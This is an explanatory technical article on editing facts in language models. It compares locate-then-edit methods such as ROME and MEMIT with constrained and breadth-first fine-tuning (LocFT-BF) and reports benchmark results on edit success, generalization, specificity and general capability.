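# Alternatives to locate-then-edit: constrained fine-tuning, null-space projection and retrieval editing

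## What is a model edit, and what does locate-then-edit assume?

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes particular facts in a trained language model's answers without retraining the whole model. Models learn many facts from their training text, but some are wrong and others become outdated. Retraining a large model to fix a few of them costs far more than the fix is worth. The best-known editing methods, called locate-then-edit, look for the place in the network where a fact seems to be stored and change the weights (the numbers that training sets) there. Other methods train the model on the new fact while limiting how far the weights may move, or leave the weights alone and keep the new fact in a separate memory or in the prompt.

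Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, *is in the city of*, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but is meant to change the object, here to Paris. The new object is deliberately false because an unedited model gives it a very low probability, so if the model answers "Paris" after the edit, the edit almost certainly caused it.

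Triples have a direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" counts as a separate fact from its reverse and needs its own edit. Triples also leave out much of what a model learns, such as procedures, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) attributes the field's focus on triples to convenience, since they offer a clear unit to change, a target answer and established metrics. Whether findings about triples apply to other kinds of learning remains an open question.

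### Where the edit goes

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, cuts a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its hidden state. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, cuts the name of the tower into "Space", "Need" and "le". The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J and 48 in the smaller GPT-2 XL. Each layer $l$ adds two contributions to the hidden state $h$ of a token:

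$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $a^l$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the hidden state of the final token determines the probabilities for the next word.

An MLP consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The editors discussed here change the second one, the output matrix $W$, which maps a vector $k$, called the key, to a vector $v = Wk$, called the value. At the token "le", the hope is that $k$ encodes "Space Needle" and that $v$ encodes facts about it, including that it is in Seattle.

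Geva et al. (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this reading its first substantial evidence. They sampled 160 individual units from the MLPs of a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each unit most. Annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every unit; one in the top layer responded to text about television shows. Geva et al. treat each unit as a small memory with its own key and value, while locate-then-edit takes the coarser view that the whole vector of activations is a single key and the whole matrix is the memory. In at least 68% of their examples, the word that a layer as a whole favoured was not the favourite of any single unit in it, which fits the coarser view rather well.

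A matrix $W$ can act as a memory that maps keys to values. To store many pairs, we put the keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values in the matching columns of $V$, then choose $W$ so that $WK$ is as close as possible to $V$ in squared error. Transformers aren't trained by solving this problem, but the editing formulas below all assume that a trained transformer's $W$ behaves as if it were the solution.

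### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find which layers do the lookup. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of" as usual, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens, enough to make the model lose the answer. For this very prompt, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, report that the probability of Seattle drops from 0.923 to 0.001.
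3. The last run begins with the same noise, but the experimenter puts back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer, and lets the later computation proceed from there.

If the probability of Seattle climbs back, the restored state carried much of what the model needed. The measure is the indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o] - P_{*}[o],$$

where $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the right object $o$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o]$ is its probability once the clean state $h$ is back in place.

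Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one hidden state, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP and 1.6 for attention. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once because restoring a single layer's MLP output had almost no effect. This suggests that the effect depends on a range of middle layers rather than any single one.

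Individual facts can differ from the average pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" and the last token hardly mattered. That pattern still appears on average in newer models. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules (formulas, their descriptions and worked instances) in Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3 and again found the strongest effects at the last subject token. The layers where effects peaked were less consistent. In GPT-J, they were layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and layers 13–15 for instances.

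Meng and colleagues hypothesized from their traces that, during recall, MLPs in the middle layers process the subject at its last token and add its properties to the hidden state, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, it is enough to find the right region, without locating each fact separately.

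### Writing one fact, then thousands

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper, tests the hypothesis by writing a fact into one output matrix, at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. It first computes a key $k_*$ by running the model on random snippets of text that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the vectors that enter $W$ at the last subject token.

The next step uses gradient descent to search for the value $v_*$, an output vector that makes the model continue with Paris when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. No weights have changed yet.

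The last step puts the pair into the matrix. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that disturbs the old associations as little as possible while returning exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C = KK^T$ records which directions ordinary keys occupy, and ROME estimates it from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the target value and the value the old matrix returns. The change to the matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is one column multiplied by one row. An edit takes about two seconds.

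Exactness becomes a burden when the edits pile up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied ROME to GPT-J one fact at a time and saw it work well up to 10 edits and degrade from 32. Their own method, MEMIT, gives up the exact constraint and settles for a small total error. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains why: thousands of exact demands on one matrix would probably conflict with each other or wreck the model. MEMIT's objective is

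$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\tilde{\Delta}} \Big( \|(W+\tilde{\Delta})K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\tilde{\Delta})K_0 - V_0\|^2 \Big).$$

$W$ is the output matrix before the edit, $\tilde{\Delta}$ is any candidate change to it, and $\Delta$ is the best one. $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, one per column, and $V_1$ holds the values they should return. $K_0$ holds the preserved keys, which stand for everything the edit should leave alone, and $V_0$ holds their current values. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared entries. The first term measures the edited matrix's error on the new facts, and the second measures its error on the old ones.

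The solution takes two lines of algebra. Since $WK_0 = V_0$ before the edit, the second term shrinks to $\|\tilde{\Delta}K_0\|^2$. Write $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the error that the old matrix makes on the new facts. Setting the derivative to zero then gives $\Delta(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = RK_1^T$, and hence

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\left(K_0K_0^{T} + K_1K_1^{T}\right)^{-1}.$$

Nobody can list the keys that training wrote into the matrix, but the formula needs only the product $K_0K_0^T$. MEMIT estimates this product as $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$, where the expectation is an average over 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 15,000 for GPT-J. When Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the model retained other facts better, but fewer edits succeeded.

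This protection is partial. The inverse matrix shrinks the update along directions that feature heavily in the preserved keys, but the objective still allows some damage to old facts whenever that improves the fit to the new ones. ROME makes a similar trade-off but requires an exact fit to the new fact. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) therefore treats the two methods as versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and least squares in MEMIT.

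MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model produce the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to make up a sixth of the difference between the current hidden state and this target, layer 4 to make up a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes up the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step, because a change in one layer alters the input to all later ones.

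### How researchers judge an edit

In the narrowest sense, an edit works if the model now answers "Paris" to the prompt the editor used. Edit success, also called efficacy or reliability, is the share of edits that pass this test. Generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts, such as "You can find the Space Needle in the city of". Specificity, or locality, measures whether other answers stayed the same. A model that now places every Seattle landmark in Paris fails on this measure. Studies differ in how they score an answer as correct, and that alone can change the results considerably.

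In MEMIT's main test, 10,000 edits to GPT-J reached 98.9% edit success and 88.6% generalization, but specificity fell from 83.5% in the unedited model to 73.7%. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures.

None of these measures would detect that a model had become worse at arithmetic. Researchers therefore also test general capability, using benchmarks unrelated to the edits. *KLOD* (2026), for instance, averages scores on five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions). Such tests matter most in sequential editing, where each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, make 2,000 edits in twenty successive batches of 100. MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts in a single batch, which is a different and in some ways gentler test.

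Most of the facts come from two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each of which replaces a true fact with a false one. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its rephrased prompts include "Gazi University is headquartered in", and its specificity prompts ask about other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. These organisations share the relation and the true object with the edited fact, so an imprecise edit is likely to change the model's answers about them too.

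ZsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is an older question-answering set whose edits use true answers. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the target answer is 1958. Machine translation into another language and back produced the clumsier rephrasing, "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" Specificity is tested with an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. Meng and colleagues considered this a weak test of damage, and their results support that view. On GPT-2 XL, every editor they tried scored between 23% and 25%, and the unedited model scored 24.2%.

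### Three meanings of localization

People who say an editor "localizes" a fact may mean any of three practices, and confusing these practices easily leads to mistakes in arguments about whether localization matters.

Per-fact tracing means running causal tracing on a fact and editing the layer where the trace peaks. Neither ROME nor MEMIT does this, although the name locate-then-edit suggests it. It would also be hard to do reliably, because the peak layer can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Space Needle's city to layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three phrasings for the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, found many that peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, and reported that a fact's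 trace does not predict how well an edit at a given layer will succeed.

ROME and MEMIT make every edit to a given model at a fixed site. The site is a layer or range of layers chosen once per model from traces averaged over many facts, and the key always comes from the last subject token. *Moir* (2026) uses the same method, with 100 prompts per model and a range of six layers. Once a site is built into software, later work can skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, edited moral judgements with ROME at an editing library's default layer and did no tracing. Using a fixed site still relies on a claim about location, but the claim is about the average fact rather than each fact being edited.

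Confining a change requires even less, because the editor can choose which small part of the network to alter for any reason. In the constrained fine-tuning that Meng and colleagues used as a baseline, gradient training changes only one layer's MLP output matrix, and no weight in it may move beyond a set limit. They chose the layer without causal tracing, by trying several and keeping the one that scored best.

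Some of the remaining editors change the model's weights, and others leave them alone. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) computes the weight update differently from MEMIT, but it uses the same layers for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and also relies on subject-token keys. SERAC keeps new facts in an external memory and sends the questions they affect through a separate set of parameters. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt.

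| Editor | Traces each fact? | Uses a fixed site? | Confines the change to few weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | No | Yes: layers from averaged traces, last subject token | Yes |
| Constrained fine-tuning | No | Layer only, chosen by trial | Yes |
| AlphaEdit | No | Yes: layers and token position inherited from MEMIT | Yes |
| SERAC | No | No | Original weights stay as they are |
| In-context editing | No | No | Original weights stay as they are |

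## Can constrained fine-tuning match specialized editors?

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, in this case the edited facts. It needs no subject keys or Wikipedia statistics, and it runs on standard training software. But for several years researchers treated it as a weak baseline that makes a model overfit the new facts and forget the old ones. Results since 2024 have overturned part of that view by showing that fine-tuning equals or beats specialized editors on edit success if it can train on all the edits together. It does less well at preserving neighbouring facts.

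### A limit on how far each weight may move

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, worked on the problem before ROME existed. They wanted to change a small set of facts in a model and keep all the others. Ideally, training would solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{new}}} L(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'\in D_{\text{old}}}\big(L(x';\theta)-L(x';\theta_0)\big)\le\delta .$$

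Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the new ones. The loss $L(x;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts the answer in example $x$. $D_{\text{new}}$ holds $m$ examples of the new facts, and $D_{\text{old}}$ holds $n$ examples of the facts that should stay unchanged. The constraint lets the average loss on the old facts rise by at most $\delta$.

Enforcing this would mean rechecking all the old facts throughout training, which costs too much. Zhu and colleagues therefore put the limit on the weights, on the reasoning that a model whose weights have barely moved should have nearly the same loss as before:

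$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{new}}} L(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta-\theta_0\|_{\infty}\le\delta .$$

The norm with the infinity sign is the largest change in any single weight, so no weight may end up further than $\delta$ from where it began. Training takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the result back inside the limit:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0+\min\{\max\{\theta-\theta_0,\,-\delta\},\,\delta\},$$

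with the minimum and maximum applied to each weight separately.

For example, a model might have two weights that start at (0.50, −0.20), each allowed to change by at most 0.01. A gradient step moves them to (0.53, −0.21), changes of +0.03 and −0.01. The projection reduces the first change to +0.01 and keeps the second, which is exactly at the limit, giving (0.51, −0.21). Later steps start from there, but the projection still measures changes from (0.50, −0.20), so further training cannot push the first weight past 0.51. Zhu and colleagues also tried limiting the overall length of the change, which shrinks both changes by the same factor and here gives about (0.509, −0.203). Limiting each weight separately produced more stable results.

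Their main test model was BERT-Base, a 12-layer network that fills in masked words. They first trained it on 34,039 facts until it answered 50.5% of the test questions correctly. Then they changed 32 of those facts, such as the city where a person was born, and trained only the last layer on the new versions. Without a limit, the model gave the new answer 82.5% of the time, but its accuracy on the other facts fell to 1.1%. With the limit, it gave the new answer 77.8% of the time, and its accuracy on the other facts was 43.4%.

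The size of the limit determines the balance between learning the changed facts and retaining the others. In a BERT-Base model without the extra training on facts, a limit of 0.001 on the first layer's weights gave 15.6% accuracy on the changed facts and 27.8% on the others. Raising the limit to 0.004 increased accuracy on the changed facts to 71.3% but reduced it to 17.7% on the others. Zhu and colleagues chose the limit with the highest average of the two accuracies.

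The method worked less well on larger sets of edits. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to change 512 facts, training the best single layer gave 72.9% accuracy on those facts, but accuracy on the rest dropped to 21.1%. They suspected that one layer has too little capacity for so many changes. The best layer to train also shifted from the last to the first as the number of edits grew, which they found by trying different layers rather than by tracing where the model stores facts.

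### Which part of the answer to train on

This work led to two baselines, FT-L and FT-M. Both usually train MLP weights in one layer, and they differ mainly in which answer tokens contribute to the loss.

FT-L computes the loss at a single position. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes that position as the last token of the answer. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) places it at the last token of the prompt and calls the option "prompt-last". Either way, the model gets little useful training on an answer of several tokens, such as "John Creasey". FT-M trains on every token of the answer, predicting each one from the prompt and the answer tokens before it, and leaves the prompt tokens out of the loss.

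Baseline names don't reliably identify the method used. For example, *DynEdit* (2026) uses "FT-L" for LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in the last layer. LoRA freezes the original matrices and learns a small addition to each, built from two thin matrices. AdaLoRA, another common fine-tuning baseline, is a variant that gives more of these additions to the matrices that seem to matter most.

FT-L can handle a single edit. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) lists its results for facts edited one at a time in GPT-2 XL. On CounterFact, FT-L reached 99.1% edit success but only 48.7% generalization. Fine-tuning's poor reputation comes mostly from how it performs as edits accumulate.

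### Why fine-tuning looked weak

Yang and colleagues examined the code of existing fine-tuning editors and found that it trained the model on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing through the whole dataset many times, usually in small groups of examples called mini-batches. Depth-first training does nothing to preserve earlier edits as later ones change the weights.

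To test whether the order mattered, they made 1,000 ZsRE edits in each of three models with a batch size of one fact, changing only the order. The table shows edit success in percent, with depth-first before the arrow and breadth-first after it.

| Editor | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 41.1 → 100.0 | 58.7 → 99.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 2.5 → 88.5 | 3.4 → 90.6 |
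| RoseLoRA | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 4.1 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| FT-L | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

They then split the LLaMA edits into five groups of 200 and tracked each group during FT-M training. At the end of depth-first training, accuracy rose with each group, from 51% on the first to 96% on the last, which is strong evidence that later edits overwrote earlier ones. Breadth-first training brought every group to between 97% and 99%.

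The same pattern appears in models that process images as well as text. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that editors that train the model's weights scored considerably higher on the latest quarter of a sequence of edits than on the earliest quarter.

Changing the order did little for RoseLoRA or FT-L. Yang and colleagues attribute this to RoseLoRA's very small set of trainable weights and to FT-L's single-token loss. The FT-L explanation fits ZsRE well, since 77.1% of the target answers in the 3,000-edit sample used in *KLOD* have more than one token. It fits CounterFact badly, because only 1.3% of the targets there have more than one token and FT-L still scored between 0% and 0.6%. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues added an end marker to every target answer. If FT-L's loss covered only that marker, training would teach the model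 only to stop.

FT-M still reduced the model's general capability under breadth-first training. LLaMA-3-8B scored 57.3% on general capability before editing, 28.3% after depth-first training and 39.3% after breadth-first training. Yang and colleagues suspected the batch size, because a gradient computed from one fact is noisy and can push the weights in directions that help nothing else. Averaging the gradient over a mini-batch reduces this noise, and larger batches recovered much of the lost capability but slightly reduced generalization.

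With the settings in *KLOD* (3,000 facts, batches of 100 and 25 passes), training updates the weights 750 times. Training on each fact separately 25 times would update them 75,000 times.

Yang (2026), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a set of conference slides, sums up the argument as "Wrong pipeline, wrong conclusion."

### LocFT-BF against the specialized editors

Yang and colleagues combined the changes in an editor called LocFT-BF, short for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. It trains in mini-batches and updates only a small part of the network, chosen for each model by a sweep over layers and modules. That part is the MLP output matrix in LLaMA-3-8B (layer 22) and Qwen2.5-7B (layer 6), and the whole of layer 23 in Mistral-7B. Since Zhu and colleagues' work, the constraint has shifted from how far each weight may move towards which weights may change.

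The main comparison used 3,000 edits from each of three datasets: ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, which draws on real changes to Wikipedia facts. The six competitors were MEMIT, AlphaEdit, WISE, RECT, RLEdit and UltraEdit. WISE stores edits in a side memory, and RECT keeps only the largest relative changes from a ROME-style update. RLEdit trains a second network to produce the weight changes, while UltraEdit computes them with light linear algebra. The models had to write their answers freely, which is harder than the common test that supplies the correct earlier tokens of each answer.

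Each pair in the table shows LocFT-BF's score, then the best score among the other six editors, both in percent. The last column shows general capability before and after editing with LocFT-BF.

| Dataset and model | Edit success | Generalization | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, LLaMA | 99.0 / 66.7 | 75.8 / 59.4 | 57.3 → 57.0 |
| ZsRE, Mistral | 98.9 / 40.4 | 49.6 / 23.4 | 44.8 → 42.7 |
| ZsRE, Qwen | 98.9 / 54.6 | 74.4 / 47.6 | 58.5 → 59.1 |
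| CounterFact, LLaMA | 99.7 / 94.3 | 33.2 / 48.5 | 57.3 → 57.1 |
| CounterFact, Mistral | 99.7 / 57.6 | 39.5 / 28.2 | 44.8 → 41.5 |
| CounterFact, Qwen | 99.7 / 68.4 | 11.8 / 40.9 | 58.5 → 58.5 |
| WikiBigEdit, LLaMA | 98.9 / 72.7 | 73.8 / 65.4 | 57.3 → 56.9 |
| WikiBigEdit, Mistral | 98.9 / 60.8 | 75.0 / 46.5 | 44.8 → 42.4 |
| WikiBigEdit, Qwen | 99.4 / 74.2 | 53.3 / 59.2 | 58.5 → 59.8 |

LocFT-BF had the highest edit success in all nine cases, by 33.7 points on average. Its narrowest margin was over AlphaEdit, whose results vary widely between models and studies. It also had the best generalization in six cases, but it generalized poorly on CounterFact in LLaMA and especially Qwen.

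LLaMA and Qwen lost little general capability. Yang's slides list the loss as at most 0.33% in every setting, but it reached 3.4 points in the Mistral results.

LocFT-BF took between 0.24 and 0.98 seconds per edit on average, while the specialized editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit took between 8.7 and 14.2 seconds. UltraEdit, which is also a specialized editor, was generally the fastest.

Yang and colleagues next raised the number of ZsRE edits to 100,000 in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. LocFT-BF kept near-perfect edit success and preserved general capability, though generalization declined. RLEdit and UltraEdit, the only other methods they considered suitable for the test, lost capability sharply after 20,000 edits.

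They also tested larger Qwen2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with 1,000 edits each time. Edit success stayed above 98%, but generalization fell from 83.4% in the smallest model to between 65% and 70% in the two largest. Sweeping over layers would have taken too much compute at that size, so they reused the 7B model's layer number or scaled it to the new depth, and both worked. In the largest run, they made 100,000 edits to the 72B model. Edit success was 99.8% and generalization was 57.6%, while general capability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

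### When edits arrive one at a time

A fair objection to all of this is that LocFT-BF has the whole set of edits from the start and returns to every fact many times, so it faces much less risk of forgetting. The name "sequential editing" suggests that edits arrive over time and that the editor must deal with each one as it comes. *KLOD*, which uses the same training protocol, states that the protocol is not online editing.

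Yang and colleagues reply that real updates seldom arrive strictly one by one, so an operator can collect them and train on small batches. They add that when an edit can't wait, the operator can add it to the list of all previous edits and train on the whole list again. They consider this practical because training is quick and the list is tiny compared with the model's original training text.

Their own timings give 0.27 seconds per edit for LLaMA on ZsRE. If that rate stays constant, one round of training takes about 13 minutes for 3,000 facts and seven and a half hours for 100,000. Retraining on all the facts so far after every new edit, from the first to the 3,000th, would take about 14 days in total. Retraining after every 100 edits would take about three and a half hours in total. The replies are therefore convincing for periodic updates, but much less so for a service that must correct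 thousands of facts immediately.

Retraining also requires the operator to keep every past edit, and an editor that can revisit its whole history has an easier task than one that can't. Some 2026 papers separate the two cases. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) excludes several editors that aren't locate-then-edit methods from its main tables because they don't support changing exactly one fact per step. It reports them separately under their official settings.

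*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested fine-tuning under the strict rule. For each edit, it trained a new LoRA adapter in the layers that locate-then-edit methods use and merged it into the model before the next edit. Performance had degraded badly by 6,000 edits. The method tested was not LocFT-BF, but the result suggests that fine-tuning is not especially resistant to forgetting without access to earlier edits.

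Specialized editors can also benefit from receiving all the edits at once. MEMIT did well on Meng and colleagues' single batch of 10,000 edits, but its edit success fell as low as 10.8% on one dataset in Yang and colleagues' test. The models and scoring also differed, so the protocol can't account for the whole gap. Still, a comparison that gives both fine-tuning and the specialized editors all the edits together would be more informative, and one already exists.

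### Adding examples to the training data

Gangadhar and Stratos tested fine-tuning on the same task as MEMIT, making 10,000 edits to GPT-J at once. They kept the training method the same and changed the training data.

They computed the loss only on the answer, not the prompt. For each edit they added 15 "pseudo-paraphrases", which are copies of the prompt with random text in front, and 20 random facts that should stay the same, such as the founding of Crate & Barrel in Chicago. They checked that none of these facts appeared in the evaluation. The model trained on 360,000 examples in total, which took a little over two hours on eight GPUs.

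CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Each addition had a distinct effect on this benchmark. The rows below the unedited model build on one another, except for MEMIT.

| Training on GPT-J | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Loss on the whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
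| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| With pseudo-paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| With random unedited facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| The same data, layers 3–5 only | 98.8 | 96.8 | 80.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Adding pseudo-paraphrases to the training data raised generalization by 30 points, and adding unedited facts raised specificity by 34. With both, ordinary fine-tuning matched MEMIT. Training only layers 3 to 5 then raised its generalization and specificity above MEMIT's.

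Those layers are in the range that MEMIT edits, so the result could be taken as support for localization, but the gain may instead come from training fewer layers, whichever they are. Gangadhar and Stratos didn't try other groups of layers with the same data, and they also switched from LoRA to full training of the chosen layers.

Zhu and colleagues had earlier mixed unedited facts into training, with little benefit. With 512 edits in BERT's last layer, accuracy on unedited facts rose only from 14.7% to 15.3%, and in the first layer it fell. It is hard to say why mixing in unedited facts worked so much better in GPT-J, because the model, the data and the limit on the weights all differed.

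The training that improved these scores also made GPT-J's writing repetitive, which the scores don't capture. A fluency measure based on the variety of its word sequences fell from 622 to 352. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data raised fluency to 609 and lowered the combined score for edit success, generalization and specificity only from 86.5 to 84.8. Gangadhar and Stratos left tests of general capability for later work.

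For single edits, the approach did less well on CounterFact. Even with similar unedited facts in place of random ones, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL reached a combined score of 83.1, compared with 89.2 for ROME. On ZsRE, fine-tuning beat ROME.

Yang and colleagues used the same idea to answer the complaint about LocFT-BF's weak generalization on CounterFact. They point out that the dataset's test prompts put irrelevant text before the question. In one, an unrelated name and a number come before a question about which sport Dave Winfield plays. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already train on prompts with random prefixes, but LocFT-BF had not. When Yang and colleagues gave it five such prefixes per edit, generalization rose from 33.2% to 50.9% in LLaMA, from 39.5% to 49.7% in Mistral, and from 11.8% to 44.9% in Qwen. All three scores are higher than MEMIT's, though by only 2.5 points in LLaMA, and general capability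 hardly changed.

The reply is partly convincing, but another of their results suggests that prefixes aren't the only factor. They also ran LocFT-BF without prefixes in LlamaFactory, a widely used training library. Generalization on CounterFact was 71.5% in LLaMA, more than twice the score of their own code and well above the version with prefixes. They attribute the difference to low-level details, such as whether the program averages the loss over tokens or over examples. Because such small choices can move a score by 38 points, a gap of a few points between two editors is weak evidence that one is better.

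The LlamaFactory runs also included training the whole network, which gave 95.1% generalization in LLaMA but cut general capability from 57.3% to 31.5%. Restricting the change to one part of the network seems to keep the rest of the model usable, although Qwen lost only 5 points when the whole network was trained.

### Editing longer texts

The experiments so far changed short answers. Xiong and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning could also teach a model a passage of free text, where earlier papers had reported that it failed. They suspected the training settings and varied four of them:

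- whether the loss covers one token or the whole target text
- whether to train one layer or all of them
- which matrices to train within a layer
- whether to use the chat format that the model saw during its instruction training

The choice of loss mattered most. Training one MLP output matrix in LLaMA-3-8B on every target token gave an overall semantic similarity score of 85.1, compared with 37.6 when the loss was applied at a single position. FT-L's weakness is obvious on long texts, where one token is a tiny part of what the model has to learn. The chat format also helped in every setting.

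The best configuration, FT-UKE, trains the MLP output matrix of one middle layer on all target tokens. It was compared with UnKE and AnyEdit, two editors built for long texts. On one of the two datasets, LLaMA-3-8B's answers to rephrased questions had a 97.1% overlap with the target text after FT-UKE edits, measured by matching word sequences, against 77.6% after AnyEdit edits. On the other dataset, FT-UKE led AnyEdit by an average of 6.8 points for single edits, and its lead over the best specialized editor grew to 10.8 points in batches of 100. AdaLoRA did very well on single edits, but its overall word-overlap score fell from 70.6 to 22.1 when the batch size rose to 100.

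FT-UKE had a higher overall score than AnyEdit, but it disturbed unrelated answers more in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, a trade-off the overall score doesn't show. *AnyEdit++* (2026) also found FT-UKE strong on long texts, and tried to improve it further by dividing the text at more natural points.

Xiong and colleagues also showed that a general benchmark can easily miss damage from an edit. Across seven editors, LLaMA-3-8B lost at most 1.6 points of accuracy on a few MMLU questions asked after each edit. But when they compared the model's answers on unrelated texts and facts before and after the edit, similarity in meaning had fallen by 14 to 23 points.

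### What happens to neighbouring facts

That result matters for LocFT-BF because Yang and colleagues did not report specificity. They measured general capability instead, which they consider a more direct and rigorous check for damage. *KLOD* reports specificity from a rerun of the official LocFT-BF code with the published settings. The rerun made 3,000 edits and counted how often the edited model's predictions for unrelated prompts matched the original model's.

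Edit success stayed at 99.6% or higher in every case, but specificity fell. On CounterFact, specificity was 1.9% in LLaMA-3-8B and 8.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the edited LLaMA model changed nearly all of its answers about facts that resembled the edited ones. Repeating the LLaMA run with other random seeds gave almost the same result. On ZsRE, where the answers to unrelated questions are easier to preserve, specificity was 51.2% in LLaMA and 68.7% in Qwen.

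LLaMA also lost general capability in the rerun, falling from 62.1% to 41.9% after the CounterFact edits, whereas Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss. Both studies used the same code, so the disagreement is hard to explain. It makes the claim that general capability is preserved less certain for CounterFact than for ZsRE, where the two studies agree.

Specialized editors also did poorly on CounterFact specificity, which measures how well an edit preserves neighbouring facts. In LLaMA, AlphaEdit scored 15.8%, UltraEdit 6.4% and ROME 1.0%. In Qwen, UltraEdit scored 12.9%, while ROME and AlphaEdit scored below 1%. LocFT-BF ranked second or third of the four methods in each model.

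*KLOD* traces the damage to cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Write $z_v$ for the score that the model assigns to token $v$ before it turns scores into probabilities, $p(v)$ for the resulting probability, and $a$ for the target token. The gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-\mathbb{1}[v=a],$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. Training raises the target's score and lowers all the others, and it goes on doing so until the target's probability is 1. Nothing in the loss preserves the proportions among the other tokens.

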